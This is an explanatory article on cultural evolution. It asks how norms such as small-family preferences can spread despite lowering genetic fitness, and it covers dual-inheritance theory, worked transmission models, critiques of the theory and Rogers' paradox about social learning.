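# Can culture spread behavior that lowers genetic fitness?

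## What counts as genetically maladaptive culture?

Cultural evolution is the change over time in the beliefs, norms and skills that people learn from one another. One of the oldest claims in the field is that a norm can spread even if the people who follow it leave fewer descendants than they otherwise would. This could happen because people get their genes from two parents but can get their ideas from almost anyone.

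A teacher might put off having a family until she has her degree and a job, and then have only one child. Over a thirty-year career with thirty new pupils a year, she would teach 900 children. If one in a hundred came to want a long education and a profession before a family, she would pass her ambitions to nine people but her genes to only one. If some of those nine also became teachers, the ambition could keep spreading even though the people who hold it have few children. These numbers are invented, but Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, uses teachers to make the same point: they pass on the value of education to other people's children and are themselves visible examples of it.

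A person's genetic fitness is the expected contribution of her genes to later generations. Researchers can't observe this expected value for a single person, so they usually count children or grandchildren and average over many people who behave alike. Inclusive fitness also counts a person's effects on her relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Relatedness is roughly the chance that a relative has inherited a copy of a given gene of hers through shared descent. It is one half for a child or full sibling, and one quarter for a grandchild, niece or nephew. A teacher who pays for her sister's fertility treatment therefore raises her own inclusive fitness a little, however many children she has herself.

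### Learning from people other than parents

Social learning means acquiring behavior or beliefs from other people by imitation, teaching or observation. Individual learning means finding out what works by trial and error. The two overlap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007), even someone who experiments alone does so among buildings, crops and tools that earlier people shaped. The distinction is still good enough for most purposes, and the field uses it to define culture. Mesoudi's (2024) encyclopedia article, also titled *Cultural Evolution*, defines culture as any socially learned information, from attitudes and skills to languages and institutional rules. Cultural variants are alternative beliefs, norms or practices that a person can learn from others, such as "profession first" and "children young".

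Vertical transmission is learning from one's parents. Oblique transmission is learning from other members of the parents' generation, such as teachers, and horizontal transmission is learning from peers. Epidemiologists first used these terms for the routes that diseases take, according to the textbook chapter *Vertical and horizontal transmission*. A norm of having no children cannot pass from parent to child, and a norm of having one child passes vertically to fewer people than a norm of having four. Neither limit applies when people learn from someone other than their parents. Oblique and horizontal transmission can also be fast, since one teacher reaches many pupils.

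Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people whom others respect and attend to, including in matters unrelated to those people's success. *Cultural Evolution*, a handbook chapter by Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), explains it by the difficulty every learner has in deciding whom to copy. If one hunter's spear visibly flies further, a young hunter should copy him. But skill is often hard to see, so the learner looks for success instead, such as wealth or many friends. Success also takes time to judge, and it is quicker to watch whom everyone else is watching. In an experiment cited in the chapter, adults designing a virtual arrowhead copied people who had received attention from others, particularly when they were struggling with the task themselves.

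The learner also cannot tell which of the great hunter's habits made him great. It may have been his choice of spear, the hour he sets out, or the god he worships. Copying all of them is reasonable, but it can also lead the learner to adopt habits that lower genetic fitness. Pupils who admire a teacher for her learning may also adopt her views on when to have children.

Conformist bias is a tendency to adopt the most common variant more often than its frequency alone would predict. Suppose that 60 of the 100 adults in a village limit their family size. A learner who copies one adult at random will adopt the small-family norm with probability 0.6, while a conformist learner will adopt it with a higher probability, say 0.75. Because random copying also leads most learners to do what the majority does, that pattern alone is not evidence of conformist bias. Experiments have found that some people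 learn in the conformist way and others ignore frequency altogether, and Chudek and colleagues report that theorists disagree about how widespread the bias should be. Conformist bias slows the spread of a small-family norm while the norm is rare and speeds it up once a majority has adopted it.

### Maladaptive for whom, and compared with what?

A behavior is genetically maladaptive if it lowers inclusive fitness compared with an alternative open to the same person in the same environment. The right comparison for the teacher is therefore with what she could have done herself, such as starting a family at 25 on a smaller salary, and not with her great-grandmother, who may have raised eight children on a farm in a life the teacher could not have lived. If a second and third child would have survived and had children of their own, stopping at one was maladaptive for her. This is a claim only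 about descendants, and she may still have been happier and more useful with one child than with three.

The answer can differ between a person and her parents. Imagine a couple with a daughter, a son and a small farm. If both children marry and split the land, each raises two children. If the daughter enters a convent and leaves her share to her brother, he raises five. Her choice costs her two children of her own at one half each, a loss of 1. It brings her three extra nieces and nephews at one quarter each, a gain of 0.75. Her inclusive fitness falls by 0.25. Her parents, meanwhile, have five grandchildren instead of four, and since each grandchild counts one quarter, they gain 0.25. (The brother does best of all, with a net gain of 1.)

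More generally, if the daughter gives up *c* children and her brother raises *b* extra ones as a result, the parents gain whenever *b* is larger than *c*, while the daughter gains only if *b* is larger than 2*c*. When *b* is between *c* and 2*c*, the parents gain from a decision that harms her. Whether the convent is maladaptive therefore depends on whose fitness is being considered, and it also matters who made the decision. The dispute over monks' families depends on the same kind of calculation.

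According to some accounts of the fall in birth rates, small families reduce the individual's genetic fitness but help the group, because groups with few children per couple do better in the competition for economic development and attract more immigrants. This is an example of cultural group selection, in which cultural variants spread because the groups that have them outlast, outgrow or are imitated by other groups. A variant that spreads this way can help the group grow and still be genetically maladaptive for the individual.

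Whether a behavior counts as maladaptive also depends on how many generations are counted. A teacher whose only child has three children has as many grandchildren as a colleague whose three children have one each. Several theorists have proposed that small families leave more descendants in the long run, because parents who divide their wealth among many heirs risk leaving them all with lower social status, and the heirs may then fail to marry or not survive a crisis. The idea is coherent, but Colleran found no evidence that small families eventually turn their advantage into more descendants, and modelers had great difficulty finding conditions in which slow-breeding lineages outlast fast-breeding ones. Colleran also asks why selection should favor a strategy that increases descendants only after several generations here when a one-generation strategy works elsewhere, and nobody seems to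 have a settled answer.

### Mismatch, hidden benefit and cultural transmission

Suppose that a behavior does appear to lower fitness. Researchers have offered three kinds of explanation, and the teacher could illustrate any of them.

Mismatch, also called adaptive lag, means that a behavior was adaptive in past environments but no longer is because the environment changed. On this account, natural selection gave people desires for sex and status, but no particular desire for a certain number of children, because for most of human history the first two were enough for people to reproduce. Contraception has since separated sex from reproduction, and two centuries is too little time for people to adapt genetically. The teacher need not have been taught to pursue status. She does so as her ancestors did, although status no longer brings children. Many evolutionary psychologists take this view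 of falling birth rates, although according to Colleran they have done almost no theoretical work on it.

In the hidden-benefit explanation, a behavior only appears to lower fitness, because the observer counted the wrong thing or stopped counting too soon. Human behavioral ecologists, who study how people respond to the benefits and drawbacks in their surroundings, tend to suspect this. In a wage economy schooling is expensive and pays well, so parents may do better with a few highly trained children than with many untrained ones. The convent example has a hidden benefit too, but only for the parents and the brother. A behavior is not maladaptive if its hidden benefit to the person who performs it is large enough. Some versions of this explanation overlap with mismatch. Parents evolved to invest in their children's skills, which used to have a natural limit, and modern labor markets have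 no obvious point at which more investment stops being worthwhile.

The remaining possibility is that people learn the behavior from others, and that the way they learn favors it even though it lowers their genetic fitness. *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model of the Conflict between Social and Biological Evolution* (Boyd and Richerson, 1976) is an early statement of this logic. It defines fitness as how effectively a trait propagates itself, through offspring for a gene and through people who learn it for a cultural variant. Suppose one trait, such as years spent in training, affects both kinds of fitness. Genetic fitness might be highest at five years and cultural fitness at fifteen, so selection on genes and selection on culture favor different amounts of training. In the model, the process settles where neither a genetic change nor a cultural change can raise its own kind of fitness, given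 the state of the other. This point is a Nash equilibrium, and it is generally not the best outcome for either.

Two chromosomes in the same body pass to children by the same rules, so whatever is good for one is good for the other. Culture is transmitted by different rules, so it can favor behavior that lowers genetic fitness. Parents transmit genes once, at conception, but they and others teach for decades, which gives people past childbearing age a larger role in culture. Mothers and fathers need not contribute equally to what a child learns, and early lessons affect which later ones the child accepts. People can also teach those who aren't related to them, so someone might gain cultural "offspring" by devoting less to children of her own. Boyd and Richerson suggest celibate priesthoods as a possible example of this.

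In their model, genes still control the capacity for culture, so that capacity must raise genetic fitness on average. Particular variants can lower fitness only because others raise it enough to compensate. Unlike mismatch, this explanation does not require a change in the environment. Learners who copy admired strangers would pick up some habits that lower their fitness even if the environment had long been stable.

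It is often hard to tell which explanation is right. People who imitate rich families with two children may see that having two children is a good strategy, or they may copy the whole way of life and have a small family as a by-product. Colleran points out that the rival models often make the same predictions about individuals. A correlation between schooling and family size doesn't help much to distinguish them, since school gives pupils both job prospects and new people to imitate. Progress depends on finding cases where the explanations make different predictions, including cases that separate transmitted culture from evoked culture, in which the same evolved psychology responds to different circumstances.

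### The origins of dual-inheritance theory

The first mathematical models of cultural transmission came from Stanford, where the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman began publishing them in 1973. These models already included learning from peers and from older people other than parents. In *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission*, Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza (1976) studied a trait that passes both genetically and by learning. Everyone is born "unskilled", and some become "skilled" before adulthood. In their 1981 book, *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, they worked out the consequences of each direction of transmission. They found, for example, that a population changes faster when people learn from peers than when they learn from parents.

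*Does biology constrain culture?* (Rogers, 1988) describes a dispute in which critics of sociobiology held that biological constraints on culture are too weak to matter. Sociobiologists replied with what Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson named the argument from natural origins, which holds that culture ought to serve genetic fitness because natural selection produced the capacity for it. Boyd and Richerson (1985) took a position between the two in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. Their dual-inheritance theory holds that human behavior evolves through two interacting systems of inheritance, genes and culture. The book contains 38 models, many of them about biases in learning and the effects of individual learning. Henrich and McElreath (2003), in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, sum up its early contribution as showing how selection on genes can produce a "semi-autonomous" inheritance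 system. The term seems fair for a capacity that evolved through selection on genes but does not always increase genetic fitness.

### Why low fertility became the standard example

Both founding books used the fall in birth rates during the demographic transition as a leading example of culture that does not maximize genetic fitness. The demographic transition is the historical fall from high to low death rates and birth rates. Over the past 200 years, people of very different religions, languages and economies have come to have about two children or fewer as they grew richer. A biologist would expect an animal with more food and safer young to raise more offspring. Yet among people who have gone through the transition, those with more wealth and status typically have no more children than others, and often fewer.

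Low fertility is also a convenient example because the behavior is reproduction itself, and governments record births. For most other customs, researchers must estimate the effect on survival and reproduction, and that estimate can be wrong. Low fertility also fits the proposed mechanism closely. In the blog post *Maladaptive ideas*, Collins quotes Boyd and Richerson's argument that beliefs that help people become educated professionals can spread even if they limit reproduction, because such professionals have high status. In another passage, reproduced in the post *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, they class the collapse of fertility among culture's "spectacular maladaptations". They also point to Old Order Anabaptists in the United States, such as the Amish, who keep largely to themselves and have large families. This is what one would expect if low fertility spreads through contact with outsiders,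 but these communities also differ from their neighbors in schooling and work, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of copying.

There are two reasons for caution about this example. First, contraceptive use is a poor proxy for a small-family norm, though modelers often treat it as one. In sub-Saharan Africa, users often have more children than non-users, because people use contraception to space births as well as to stop them. Second, most of the cultural models start from a population in which high-status people already have small families, and describe how the habit spreads to everyone else. Colleran therefore distinguishes the origin, spread and maintenance of low fertility, and allows that each may have a different cause. Copying could be the main reason small families became common even if the first people to have them were responding to the price of schooling.

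## How can a norm spread if its followers have fewer children?

The answer that Richerson and Boyd (2000) give in *Evolution*, which they call the dual inheritance argument, depends on who influences the next generation. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People learn many of their norms from people other than their parents.
2. Some norms help the people who hold them reach influential positions.
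3. Reaching those positions takes time and effort that people could otherwise spend on raising children.
4. A norm can therefore spread even though the people who hold it have fewer children.

The argument holds even if parents matter a great deal. A passage reproduced in *Hail Richerson & Boyd* mentions several studies suggesting that cultural transmission within the family is not very important, but that is a strong reading of ambiguous evidence. Colleran describes how people outside the family could influence decisions about childbearing in particular. A girl may take her first ideas about family life from her mother, but her views on contraception make no difference until she is grown up, and by then she has met many other people. If the economy has changed quickly in the meantime, her mother's advice may also be out of date.

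Influential positions are scarce. As Colleran points out, only one person can be the chief executive of a company, while most people can become parents. Because so many people compete for these positions, a norm that makes someone slightly more likely to win one can have a large effect. People notice the winner and can see how she lives, so she can spread the norm without preaching it. The norm could be about something other than children, such as "Get the best training you can," as long as the people who follow it end up with smaller families. That seems likely, since long training and long hours tend to fall in the years when people could be raising young children.

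A norm can spread even if its followers have fewer children because selection acts on cultural variants as well as on genes. Suppose, to use Richerson and Boyd's example, that people pick up drunk driving from one another. Drunk drivers die more often, which leaves fewer of them to imitate, so the habit becomes rarer even if nobody decides against it. Professional ambition could become more common through the same process, because ambitious people are more likely to end up where others will imitate them, and people can imitate someone who has no children.

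### A worked example

Whether the norm spreads depends on how much influence its followers gain and how many children they give up. McElreath and Henrich observe that many researchers study how individuals learn and make decisions, but fewer study how this learning affects a whole population. The small model below is only an illustration of how to calculate such effects, and its numbers are invented. Boyd and Richerson (1976), in *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model*, compared their own early models to parables, simple stories that make a relationship clear but may not apply to any real case.

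Suppose that a share *p* of adults hold a small-family norm. It reduces the number of children they have by a fraction *s* and raises their chance of becoming a teacher by a fraction *t*. "Teacher" here means anyone in an influential position. Young people give a weight *w* to teachers and the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, to their parents. In the next generation, the share who hold the norm is

*p*′ = (1 − *w*) × *p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *sp*) + *w* × *p*(1 + *t*)/(1 + *tp*)

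The first fraction is the share of children whose parents hold the norm, and the second is the share of teachers who hold it.

If ten of 100 couples hold the norm and *s* is 0.2, those ten have four children each while the other ninety have five. Their 40 children make up 8.2% of the 490 children in the next generation. If *t* is 1, adults who hold the norm are twice as likely as others to become teachers, so they make up 18.2% of teachers. If young people give teachers a weight of 0.3, the norm's new share is 0.7 × 8.2% plus 0.3 × 18.2%, or 11.2%. The share has grown from 10% even though the couples who hold the norm have fewer children.

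While the norm is rare, it spreads if its gain through teachers, *wt*, is larger than its loss through parents, (1 − *w*)*s*. With *s* = 0.2 and *t* = 1, it spreads if *w* is larger than one sixth.

At *w* = 0.1, the norm dies out. Its followers are still twice as likely to become teachers, but young people give teachers so little attention that this adds only 0.1 to the norm's growth rate per generation, while smaller families subtract 0.18. The norm therefore shrinks by about 8% per generation.

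At *w* = 0.3, the norm grows by about 16% per generation at first, then slows down and stops when 80% of adults hold it. (If the norm neither dies out nor takes over, it settles at *w*/*s* − (1 − *w*)/*t*, which here is 1.5 − 0.7.) Growth stops because followers have an advantage in becoming teachers only over people who don't hold the norm, and those people become rarer as it spreads. At that point, 76% of children have parents who hold the norm, and 89% of teachers hold it. With a weight of 0.7 on parents and 0.3 on teachers, 80% of the next generation adopts the norm.

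At *w* = 0.5, the norm takes over completely. Teachers now have enough influence to win over the last families without the norm, although those families have more children. Once everyone holds the norm, everyone has 20% fewer children, but nobody has a better chance of becoming a teacher, because the number of positions has not grown.

If *t* is zero, so that people who hold the norm are no more likely than others to become teachers, the norm dies out unless young people ignore their parents altogether. For the norm to spread, young people must therefore learn from outsiders who hold it more often than parents do. If *s* is 1, the norm is to have no children, and with *t* = 1 it can spread only if young people give teachers more than half the weight. Such a norm depends entirely on recruiting other people's children. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, failed to recruit enough followers,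 as Boyd and Richerson note in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*.

The process is also slow. Even at *w* = 0.5, a norm that starts with 1% of adults takes 16 generations, or about 400 years, to reach a majority. The worldwide shift to small families took about half that time. Learning from peers could speed up the spread, and *w* itself could rise. Colleran describes a model by Ihara and Feldman in which people learn more from teachers and less from parents as the average level of education rises. If parents are slightly inclined to pass on a taste for education, a small-family norm can spread along with that taste, and faster than it could from parent to child alone. In a similar model by Kendal and colleagues, a preference for low fertility can spread even when natural selection strongly favors large families, if people learn a lot from their peers and do not conform much to the existing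 norm.

### The argument from natural origins

The main objection to the formula is that it treats *w* as something genes cannot change. Genes affect how people learn, including how readily they trust a teacher. In the worked example, trusting teachers leads people to have fewer children. Someone born with a tendency to ignore teachers' views on family life would have more children on average, and some of those children would inherit the tendency. Over many generations, *w* ought to fall until the norm dies out.

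According to the argument from natural origins, as Rogers states it, natural selection would alter or destroy the capacity for culture if culturally acquired behavior tended to reduce genetic fitness. Behavior should therefore tend to increase fitness, whether or not people learn it from others. If this is right, researchers can predict human behavior by asking what would maximize fitness, and can ignore how people learn from one another.

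Boyd and Richerson accept much of the argument that genes steer culture toward genetic fitness. They follow the psychologist Donald Campbell, who called people's built-in preferences "vicarious selectors" because they partly stand in for natural selection. Pain, for example, makes people avoid a harmful practice before it kills them. In an interview with Walker, *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*, Richerson credits the biologist E. O. Wilson with the point that culture creates selection pressure for genes that steer cultural change toward genetic fitness. The dispute is over how well this steering works. As an example of its limits, Richerson and Boyd cite hot spices, which are popular even though they cause pain that should deter people from eating them.

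The argument also doesn't hold in general, because Rogers built a simple model in which natural selection favors social learning that doesn't raise average fitness. But selection could still correct the way people learn in the case of a small-family norm. To show that it wouldn't, Boyd and Richerson need to explain why people can't learn the useful things from teachers and ignore the rest.

### Why learners accept harmful norms along with useful ones

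*Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* argues that useful and harmful cultural variants reach people in the same way and are hard to tell apart. Its example is the kayak. Hunters in the North American Arctic built kayaks that sometimes weighed less than 15 kilograms and were still safe in rough, freezing seas. Someone designing one from scratch would have to choose the shape of the frame, decide whether to add a keel, and find out which animal's skin to use and when in the year to take it. There are an enormous number of combinations, and the builder would drown in most of the resulting boats. A young hunter can try one or two changes to the boats his father and cousins use, but he has no practical way to check the whole design, so he has to accept most of it on trust.

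Natural selection couldn't have solved this by giving people an inborn knowledge of kayaks, because people in other places needed dugout canoes or reed rafts, and conditions changed too quickly for genes to keep up. The same general ability to learn had to work for boats, lamps, clothing and marriage customs. Boyd and Richerson argue that an ability that works for so many things must be inaccurate about each of them. They compare it to taste. Bitterness is a fair sign of poison, but some poisons aren't bitter, and some bitter foods are edible once cooked. A chemistry laboratory on the tongue would detect poisons more accurately, but it would use far too much of the body's resources.

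People therefore have to be credulous, so they adopt bad ideas as well as good ones. Selection could make them less credulous, but then they would also miss some useful knowledge.

Their 1976 paper adds that if genes alone could produce the best behavior, selection would preserve culture only where it led to the same behavior. But if culture makes possible valuable behavior that genes could not produce, many cultural traits can fall short of the genetic optimum, as long as culture as a whole raises genetic fitness.

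Boyd told Walker about an experiment that bears on when people can tell good variants from bad ones. The cognitive scientist Bill Thompson asked people to work out a method for sorting. Few of those who worked alone found the best method. When people could copy others and see how well each of them had scored, the best method spread through the whole group, although about half of those who tried to copy it got it wrong. When people could copy others but could not see the scores, the best method remained about as rare as when people worked alone. So people are good at picking out useful variants when they can see the results. The fitness effects of a small family are much harder to see, because they appear decades later, in the number of grandchildren. A sorting experiment can't establish how people choose the size of their families, but it supports the claim that selective copying needs good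 information.

### Does the reply work for family size?

The kayak is a convenient example for Boyd and Richerson because building one is a local problem, whereas every successful ancestor, everywhere, had children. Boyd and Richerson accept that natural selection has given people specialized mental abilities for universal problems, such as avoiding inbreeding and choosing a mate. It is not obvious why selection would have left people open to a stranger's influence on how many children to have.

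One possible answer is that people can't easily work out how many children are best. Boyd and Richerson say that many important customs, including those about family organization, are difficult to try out and observe. They list the balance between work and family among the questions that people struggle to answer for themselves. This seems reasonable, since a woman can count her neighbor's children but can't see how many grandchildren the neighbor would have had with a larger or smaller family.

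People may also never have needed special resistance to small-family norms, because sex led to children whatever they believed. But this is the mismatch explanation. If Boyd and Richerson relied on it, they would give up the claim that social learning can keep fitness low even in a stable environment.

The worked example gives a rough idea of how harmful a filter would have to be for selection not to favor it. In the population where 80% hold the norm, someone born unable to learn it from teachers, but still able to learn it from parents, would on average have about 6% more children than other people. Selection would favor this resistance if missing useful teaching reduced the number of children by less than that. A general distrust of teachers would probably reduce it by much more than 6%, at least where teachers know how to build boats or treat wounds. A distrust confined to the subject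 of family size might barely reduce it. Boyd and Richerson's reply is therefore convincing against a general distrust of teachers, but much less so against the narrow kind, whose effect on the number of children nobody has measured.

### Irons's critique

William Irons, an anthropologist whom Rogers lists among the defenders of the argument from natural origins, reviewed Richerson and Boyd's *Not By Genes Alone* (2005) in *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution* (Irons 2009). He found their theory interesting but barely tested. The book contains data, but according to Irons nobody had collected any of it specifically to test the theory. He agrees with Richerson and Boyd that today's low fertility is genetically maladaptive, but he thinks mismatch, which they call the "big mistake" hypothesis, may explain it as well as social learning does. He also points out that the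 mismatch idea had already led human behavioral ecologists to do a lot of research.

Irons also disputes Richerson and Boyd's claim to predict more maladaptive behavior than behavioral ecologists do. Behavioral ecologists already expect mismatch when the environment changes, and they expect adaptations to fail occasionally even when it doesn't. Irons writes that Richerson and Boyd would need examples of older and more widespread maladaptive customs to support their claim strongly.

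In the worked example, a rare gene with a 6% advantage needs dozens of generations to become common, but small families have been spreading for only about eight. Resistance to the norm would not have evolved yet even if it had no drawbacks, so we can't use modern low fertility to judge whether filtering has serious drawbacks. A harmful norm that had lasted for several thousand years would be much better evidence, because selection would have had time to produce a filter with few drawbacks if one were possible.

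Richerson and Boyd's older example is belief in witchcraft. They describe the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed so many supposed witches that they were close to extinction. Irons finds this case persuasive, but it concerns one small group. It is also an odd example of a lasting gap, since a custom that wipes out its followers will not last long unless other groups adopt it. Richerson and Boyd also argue that witchcraft beliefs are generally maladaptive because they lead to the killing of innocent people. Irons replies, drawing on British anthropologists' studies of witchcraft, that a custom can be horrible without lowering the fitness of those who practice it. An accuser may benefit, for example, by getting rid of a rival. Irons admits that he doesn't know what the final verdict will be, but his objection is a good one, because we can't tell from the number of victims whether the accusers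 would have left more descendants without the belief.

Two more of his points, both taken from the anthropologist Lee Cronk, affect the worked example. Cronk suggested that people often use culture to manipulate one another. If so, a teacher might gain descendants by persuading other people to have fewer children, and the norm would be maladaptive for her pupils but not for her. Cronk also found that the Mukogodo people said they favored sons but in practice favored daughters. The model assumes that everyone who holds the norm acts on it. If many people profess a small-family norm but have large families anyway, a survey of attitudes would overstate *s* and therefore the norm's effect on fitness.

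Irons doubts that any of his criticisms will prove fatal to the theory, but they do weaken the evidence for it. Richerson and Boyd concede part of the problem, writing that the quantitative roles of the various forces in real cases "are scarcely known" and that they usually had to pick examples in which a single process was arguably dominant. There are no good estimates of the model's *w* and *t* for any real norm. The argument shows that a norm can spread while lowering its followers' fitness, but researchers can find out how often this has happened only with data on who copied whom and how many children each of them had.

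### What has to hold for the gap to last

A norm that lowers fitness can spread for a few generations under fairly loose conditions, but it can persist only under stricter ones.

A norm that reduces family size can last only if raising more children really makes it harder to gain influence. If influential people just happen to have small families, a norm that reduces family size less can displace it. Suppose a second norm made people just as likely to become teachers but reduced their families by only 10%. It would spread equally well through teachers and better through parents, so it would replace the first norm. Similarly, if a society made it easy to combine a career with a large family, for instance through cheap childcare, a norm of doing both should win.

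For the norm to keep spreading, young people in each generation also have to listen to outsiders. Parents who hold on to the old norm have more children, and if they keep those children away from teachers, their share of the population will grow. Whether this selection eventually removes low-fertility norms depends on how many of the children stay with the old norm and how quickly new low-fertility norms appear.

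Finally, the norm must be hard for people to filter out, which is less likely the more easily they can see its effect on their descendants. Learning from others must also continue to increase fitness overall. If the harm came to outweigh the benefit of the useful knowledge, selection would start to reduce the trust in teachers that had allowed the norm to spread.

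## Does learning from others raise a population's fitness?

Rogers showed in 1988 that a population whose members learn from one another need not have higher fitness than one in which everyone learns alone. This result, now called Rogers' paradox, counts against the argument from natural origins, which implies that learning from others should raise a population's fitness.

### Rogers' model

The argument concerns an imaginary animal, the snerdwump, which needs the right behavior, such as the right diet, for an environment that sometimes changes. A snerdwump that tries unfamiliar foods learns what is safe to eat now, but occasionally poisons itself. It could avoid that risk by eating what its elders ate, but their diet may be out of date.

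Some snerdwumps are individual learners, who always find the right behavior but pay for it in time, energy or danger. The others are imitators, who copy a randomly chosen member of the previous generation for free. Each animal inherits its way of learning and can't switch. Suppose that the right behavior adds 1 to an animal's fitness, the wrong behavior adds nothing, and individual learning costs 0.4. In each generation there is a 10% chance that the environment changes and makes everything the previous generation did wrong. (Rogers had the environment move between two states. *Rogers' Paradox*, a chapter on how to simulate the model, replaces them with an endless series of new states, because with only two an outdated behavior can become right again by luck. The equilibrium is the same.)

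An individual learner always gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, whatever the others do. An imitator's payoff depends on what there is to copy. Let *q* be the average share of the population whose behavior is right, and *x* the share who are imitators. A copied behavior is right if it was right for the animal that the imitator copied and the environment hasn't changed since, so an imitator gets 0.9*q* on average. The animals whose behavior is right are all the individual learners plus the imitators whose copied behavior still works:

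*q* = (1 − *x*) + *x* × 0.9*q*

Selection increases whichever type has the higher payoff, so the mixture stops changing when the payoffs are equal. That happens when 0.9*q* = 0.6, so *q* = 2/3. Putting this into the equation gives 2/3 = 1 − 0.4*x*, so *x* = 5/6, or about 83%.

| Share of imitators | Share whose behavior is right | Payoff to an imitator | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
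| 50% | 91% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 83% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 34% | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The first imitator does very well, because everyone it could copy has just tested the environment. As imitators spread, they increasingly copy one another. At equilibrium, an imitator's behavior originated with an individual learner who lived, on average, six generations earlier. Imitators and individual learners then both have a fitness of 0.6, the same as the population had before anyone imitated.

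More generally, if individual learning reduces the learner's payoff by *c* and the environment changes with probability *u*, the equilibrium share of imitators is (*c* − *u*)/(*c*(1 − *u*)). Imitators can spread only if *c* is larger than *u*. Changing *c* or *u* changes their share, but the average payoff still equals that of an individual learner.

Selection favors animals that do better than their neighbors, whether or not the population as a whole benefits. This explains the surprising result that the average payoff is no higher than it was without imitators, even though five sixths of the animals no longer spend effort on individual learning. It also means the result doesn't contradict human history, in which people who learned from one another settled almost every habitat on land. When half the animals are imitators, the average payoff is 0.71. The population would be better off if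 the process stopped there, but an imitator still gets 0.82 and an individual learner only 0.6, so imitators keep spreading until the gain is gone. *Model 18*, a tutorial on the evolution of social learning, compares this to a flock in which some birds find food and others follow them to it. The followers avoid searching, but they don't increase the amount of food the flock finds.

Rogers still thought human culture was plainly adaptive, and that his model must have left out the reason. In the model, successful animals are no more likely than others to be copied. Imitators don't prefer useful behavior, improve what they copy, or choose how to learn based on the quality of their information. Most later work changes one of these assumptions.

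### Ways out of the paradox

The discussion in *When does selection favor learning from the old?* gives a general condition for culture to raise a population's fitness. Culture must either reduce the fitness that individuals lose by learning for themselves or make that learning more accurate. Imitation in Rogers' model does neither, because imitators only avoid individual learning.

*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) drops the assumption that each animal has only one way of learning. A critical learner copies first, and experiments only if the copied behavior is unsatisfactory. Suppose it always judges this correctly, and judging doesn't reduce its payoff. In a population of critical learners, everyone ends up with the right behavior, so the next generation copies something wrong only if the environment has changed, which happens 10% of the time. Learning therefore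 reduces the average payoff by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, to 0.96.

Critical learning can also spread from a single individual. In the mixed population of Rogers' equilibrium, a copied behavior is right 60% of the time, so a lone critical learner has to experiment 40% of the time. Experimenting lowers its fitness by 0.16 on average, leaving a net benefit of 0.84, compared with 0.6 for everyone around it. As its descendants become common, there is more correct behavior to copy, so they do better still. Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning is stable unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often, or social learning carries a much larger fitness penalty than individual learning. Critical learning also resembles how people learn. According to *Model 18*, children imitate almost compulsively, while adolescents and adults experiment more and try to improve on what they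 learned.

Checking may itself lower fitness, however. In a population of critical learners, an imitator who never checks has a fitness of 0.9, because the behavior it copies is right 90% of the time. If checking lowers fitness by more than 0.06, critical learners do worse than that, and imitators spread among them. If it lowers fitness by more than 0.24, a critical learner can't do better than 0.6 even in Rogers' mixed population, and the paradox returns. Between those two values, the population keeps part of the gain. With a reduction of 0.1, for instance, its average fitness settles at 0.83, and imitators make up 44% of it. Franz and Nunn (2009), in *Rapid evolution of social learning*, used the same 0.1 reduction for critical learners in their simulations. Critical learning became common only when individual learning lowered fitness by a moderate amount and the environment changed at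 a moderate rate. Checking was rarely worthwhile in a very stable environment, and copying was rarely useful in a very unstable one.

Conditional learners experiment first and copy only if that fails, the reverse of what critical learners do. This strategy is useful only if individual learning can fail. Suppose individual learning succeeds half the time and lowers fitness by 0.2. Individual learners then gain 0.3 on average. A population of conditional learners gains 0.71, and a population of critical learners gains 0.87 because they usually don't need to experiment. Conditional learning does better when copying is unreliable, for example because the right behavior differs from place to place. Like critical learning, it requires the animal to recognize failure.

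Rogers' model leaves out cumulative improvement, perhaps its most obvious omission, since nobody invents a kayak in one lifetime. Ehn and Laland (2012), in *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning*, let solutions improve in steps and made more refined solutions harder to copy. This alone didn't remove the paradox. Pure imitators lost steps through copying errors and never added any, so if everyone imitated, there would eventually be nothing left to copy. A strategy that Ehn and Laland call individual refinement helped. An animal using it copies first and then always tries to improve the result. It needn't recognize that what it copied is bad, but it must be able to make it better, so it needs some way of telling an improvement from a mistake.

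Ehn and Laland also found that critical learners don't raise average fitness above that of individual learners if they accept any solution with one step of refinement. In one example where each further step brought a smaller benefit, an individual did best by accepting three steps, but the population would have done best if everyone had insisted on six. An animal that kept experimenting would have borne the whole burden itself, while its imitators shared the benefit.

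Another proposal, in *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners*, relies on a division of labor. In this model, the environment is more complex and each learner has limited cognitive resources. When learners combine copying with individual learning and can specialize in what they learn for themselves, average fitness rises. This seems closer to human life than a population of full-time imitators. A potter, for example, may copy her neighbors' farming methods but know more than they do about clay.

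Franz and Nunn also questioned Rogers' assumption that genetic change is so much slower than cultural change that the share of imitators stays fixed while behavior adjusts. In their simulations, both could change at the same pace. Individual learners multiplied after the environment changed, when the population needed them, and imitators took over again once there was useful behavior to copy. Average fitness rose by up to about 120% if the right behavior was worth ten times an animal's baseline fitness, but by less than 1% if it was worth a tenth of the baseline. This is an exception to Rogers' result, but probably not a large one for people, because genes for different ways of learning would have to become common and rare again between one environmental change and the next. That requires either very strong selection or long periods of stability.

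Deffner and McElreath (2020), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, built a version of Rogers' model with overlapping generations and again found that random copying did not raise the population's fitness. But if the right behavior helps animals survive, those that have the wrong behavior tend to die young, so older animals are more often right and are better to copy. In one comparison, social learners made up 98% of the population when the right behavior improved survival and 38% when it affected only births.

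### When copying makes a population worse off

In Rogers' model, the population's fitness can fall below 0.6 for a time, but not permanently. If imitators become too common, they do worse than individual learners, and selection reduces their number. Two later models remove this protection in different ways.

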